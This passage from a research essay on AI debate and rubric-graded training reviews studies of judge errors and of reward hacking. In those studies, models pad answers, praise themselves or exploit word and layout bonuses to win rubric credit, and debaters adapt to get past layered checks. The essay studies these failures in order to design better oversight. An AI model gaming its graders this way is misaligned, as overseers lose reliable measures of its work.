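An essential criterion had a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose a rubric for a patch has one essential criterion, that it handles empty lists, along with two important and two optional ones. A patch that crashes on empty lists but meets the other four criteria gets a reward of 2.0/3.0, or 0.67.

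Their other rule was to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single mark out of ten. This gave the strongest results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret. But nobody can see how the judge arrived at a single mark. The judge may be letting a plausible premise make up for missing evidence, as the mean does.

Separate marks may not be independent either. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that an AI judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it scores at the same time, even when the answer stays the same. A judge who marks sufficiency right after giving two 3s might be more generous than one who marks it alone. Asking about each criterion separately should avoid this, but it takes more calls to the judge.

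### Do explicit criteria help the judge?

Gunjal and colleagues found that training a model with rubrics, rather than a plain mark out of ten, raised its scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. When AI judges of several sizes had to pick the better of two answers, a rubric made all of them more accurate, and the smallest gained most. This is encouraging for AI debate, where the judge is weaker than the debaters.

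The result is less encouraging for AI debate because an AI model wrote most of the rubrics after seeing a reference answer, and debate is for questions where nobody has one. In a smaller comparison, rubrics written without a reference answer still helped, but by less. The trained model scored 23.9% with plain marks, 32.0% with those rubrics, and 35.9% with rubrics written with a reference answer.

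The small model GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the final answers on HealthBench, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly. That is less likely to explain the 7% improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

Rubrics that used the same criteria for every question, such as being concise and giving correct information, did worse than specific ones. "Acceptable, relevant and sufficient" is just as general, so a judge given only these three words may get little help from them. A judge given a specific question, such as "Did any test use an empty list?", knows what to look for.

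Even trained human judges make systematic mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that judges in real courts show anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning. The checklists they suggest could remind a judge to ask whether a quotation is genuine or a test is missing. That might help with the oversights that Michael and colleagues found, but it would not give the judge knowledge of the code.

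### How models learn to satisfy a rubric

Once a rubric is used as a reward, the model can learn to meet its criteria without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways this happens. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important.

One study measured a judge's errors by asking three stronger models whether answers really met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit during training. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, all three models rejected 39% of these newly credited criteria on medical questions at first, and 65% later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

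Both judges made the same three kinds of mistake, each in about a third of cases:

- They credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.
- They credited an answer with something it had implied or left out.
- They credited something that was merely close to what the criterion required, or on the same topic.

A debate judge could make all three mistakes. Suppose the criterion is that A has run the patch on an empty list and shown the output. A judge might credit A for saying that it ran the patch, for writing as though it had, or for discussing empty lists at length. The last mistake could also explain why Henselmans and colleagues' judges gave nearly perfect marks for relevance.

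A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. After a model was trained with that judge on medical questions, frontier models using the rubric chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same frontier models chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

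The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational and that the stronger models are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the evidence suggests that debaters would pad their arguments if a cogency score rewarded each acceptable and relevant premise. The rubric needs criteria about what the argument leaves out, and the opponent is the obvious one to supply them.

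In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a judge and measured how quickly a small model found them. In one set of tasks, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 training steps, one for a particular layout after 301, and one for praising its own answer after 478. It tended to find a weakness sooner when the rewarded habit already correlated with good answers.

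Experts use technical terms, so these terms probably accompany good arguments early in training, and a judge who favors them will be easy to exploit. Such exploitation can also lower a model's performance. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted weakness, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself.

### Can developers make a rubric harder to game?

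Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random 30% or 50% of the grading criteria at every training step. All answers to the same question were still compared fairly, because they faced the same criteria, but no single criterion was certain to be included. Without this change, the score a stronger judge gave the model's answers to new science questions peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. With it, the score fell to about 53%.

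Leaving out criteria at random reduces gaming but doesn't stop it. It also works less well when several criteria are similar. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary, and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by leaving out similar criteria as a group.

Developers can also repair the rubric before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does, or correct the judge's scores afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human choices to learn where a judge is overconfident, for example when one answer is much longer or comes from the judge's own model family, and adjusts the judge's confidence to match. On five sets of paired answers, this reduced the biases and improved predictions of what people prefer.

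The method is limited for AI debate because it brings the judge closer to human preferences, and people can prefer the wrong side too. It would need verdicts that somebody has checked, and debaters might learn new tricks that the corrections do not cover.

### Using the standards in order

The table at the start suggests using different standards for different parts of the job. Soundness is most useful where the judge can check a premise, cogency where it can't, and survival of attack where the important fact is one that a debater left out. A combined design could have three stages:

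1. Tools check every premise they can, by running the program, matching quotations to their source and repeating calculations. The judge discards premises that fail.
2. The opponent asks critical questions about the remaining premises and steps. The debater must answer with something the judge can inspect, and cannot rely on a premise if it has no answer.
3. The judge decides how well the remaining reasons support the answer and reports a probability. The people responsible compare it with a threshold that they set before the debate.

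If the dispute is about whether the patch handles an empty list, the first stage settles it, because the program crashes. Suppose instead that the crash happens only on a hospital's live system, where nobody may run experiments. Debater A says that 400 tests pass and quotes an engineer's email approving the patch. The tools confirm both. B then asks whether the engineer considered empty lists, and A can't show that the engineer did. Neither the tests nor the email shows whether the patch handles an empty list, so the judge should report a probability close to the one it started with.

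If tools check the premises first, a surprising premise that passes can stay, whereas Adhikari and Lapata's judge might discard it as implausible. Judging sufficiency last also gives padding and invented quotations less chance to shape the judge's impression.

Researchers have tried several parts of this design, mostly in separate studies and often outside debate:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| A program checks quotations before the judge relies on them | Tried in debates by Khan and colleagues |
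| The judge asks critical questions before scoring | Tried by Henselmans and colleagues on moral reasoning, but not as a training reward |
| One failed criterion fails the whole argument | Tried by Henselmans and colleagues |
| Criteria change at random during training | Tried by Yang and colleagues on medical and science answers |
| A critic can lower a mark only with an objection the judge can check | Proposed |
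| The overseers set the threshold for sufficiency in advance | Proposed |
| Human judges of AI debates use a checklist | Proposed |
| All three stages run in sequence | Proposed |

Some evidence also supports combining checks with judgment. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Both results come from training single models, so they provide little evidence of how an opponent would behave in a debate.

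More stages also mean more chances to reject a good argument. If each stage wrongly rejects 5% of good arguments, and the errors are independent, the three together reject about 14% of them.

A harder problem is that debaters will adapt. Suppose 50 of 100 bad arguments contain a flaw that tools can check, and the tools catch 90% of these. Another 30 leave a critical question unanswered, and the judge catches 60% of those. The last 20 rely on selective emphasis or obfuscation, and the judge catches only 10%. The design then stops 65 of the 100. But if training teaches the debaters to use only selective emphasis and obfuscation, it stops 10 in 100, even though the detection rate for each kind of argument is unchanged.

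Developers would therefore have to measure each stage again as training continues, just as they need to repeat Elasky and colleagues' two tests for critics and judges. The opponent is the main defence against selective emphasis, so it should have access to everything the first debater has, including the setting that switches off those ten lines of code.
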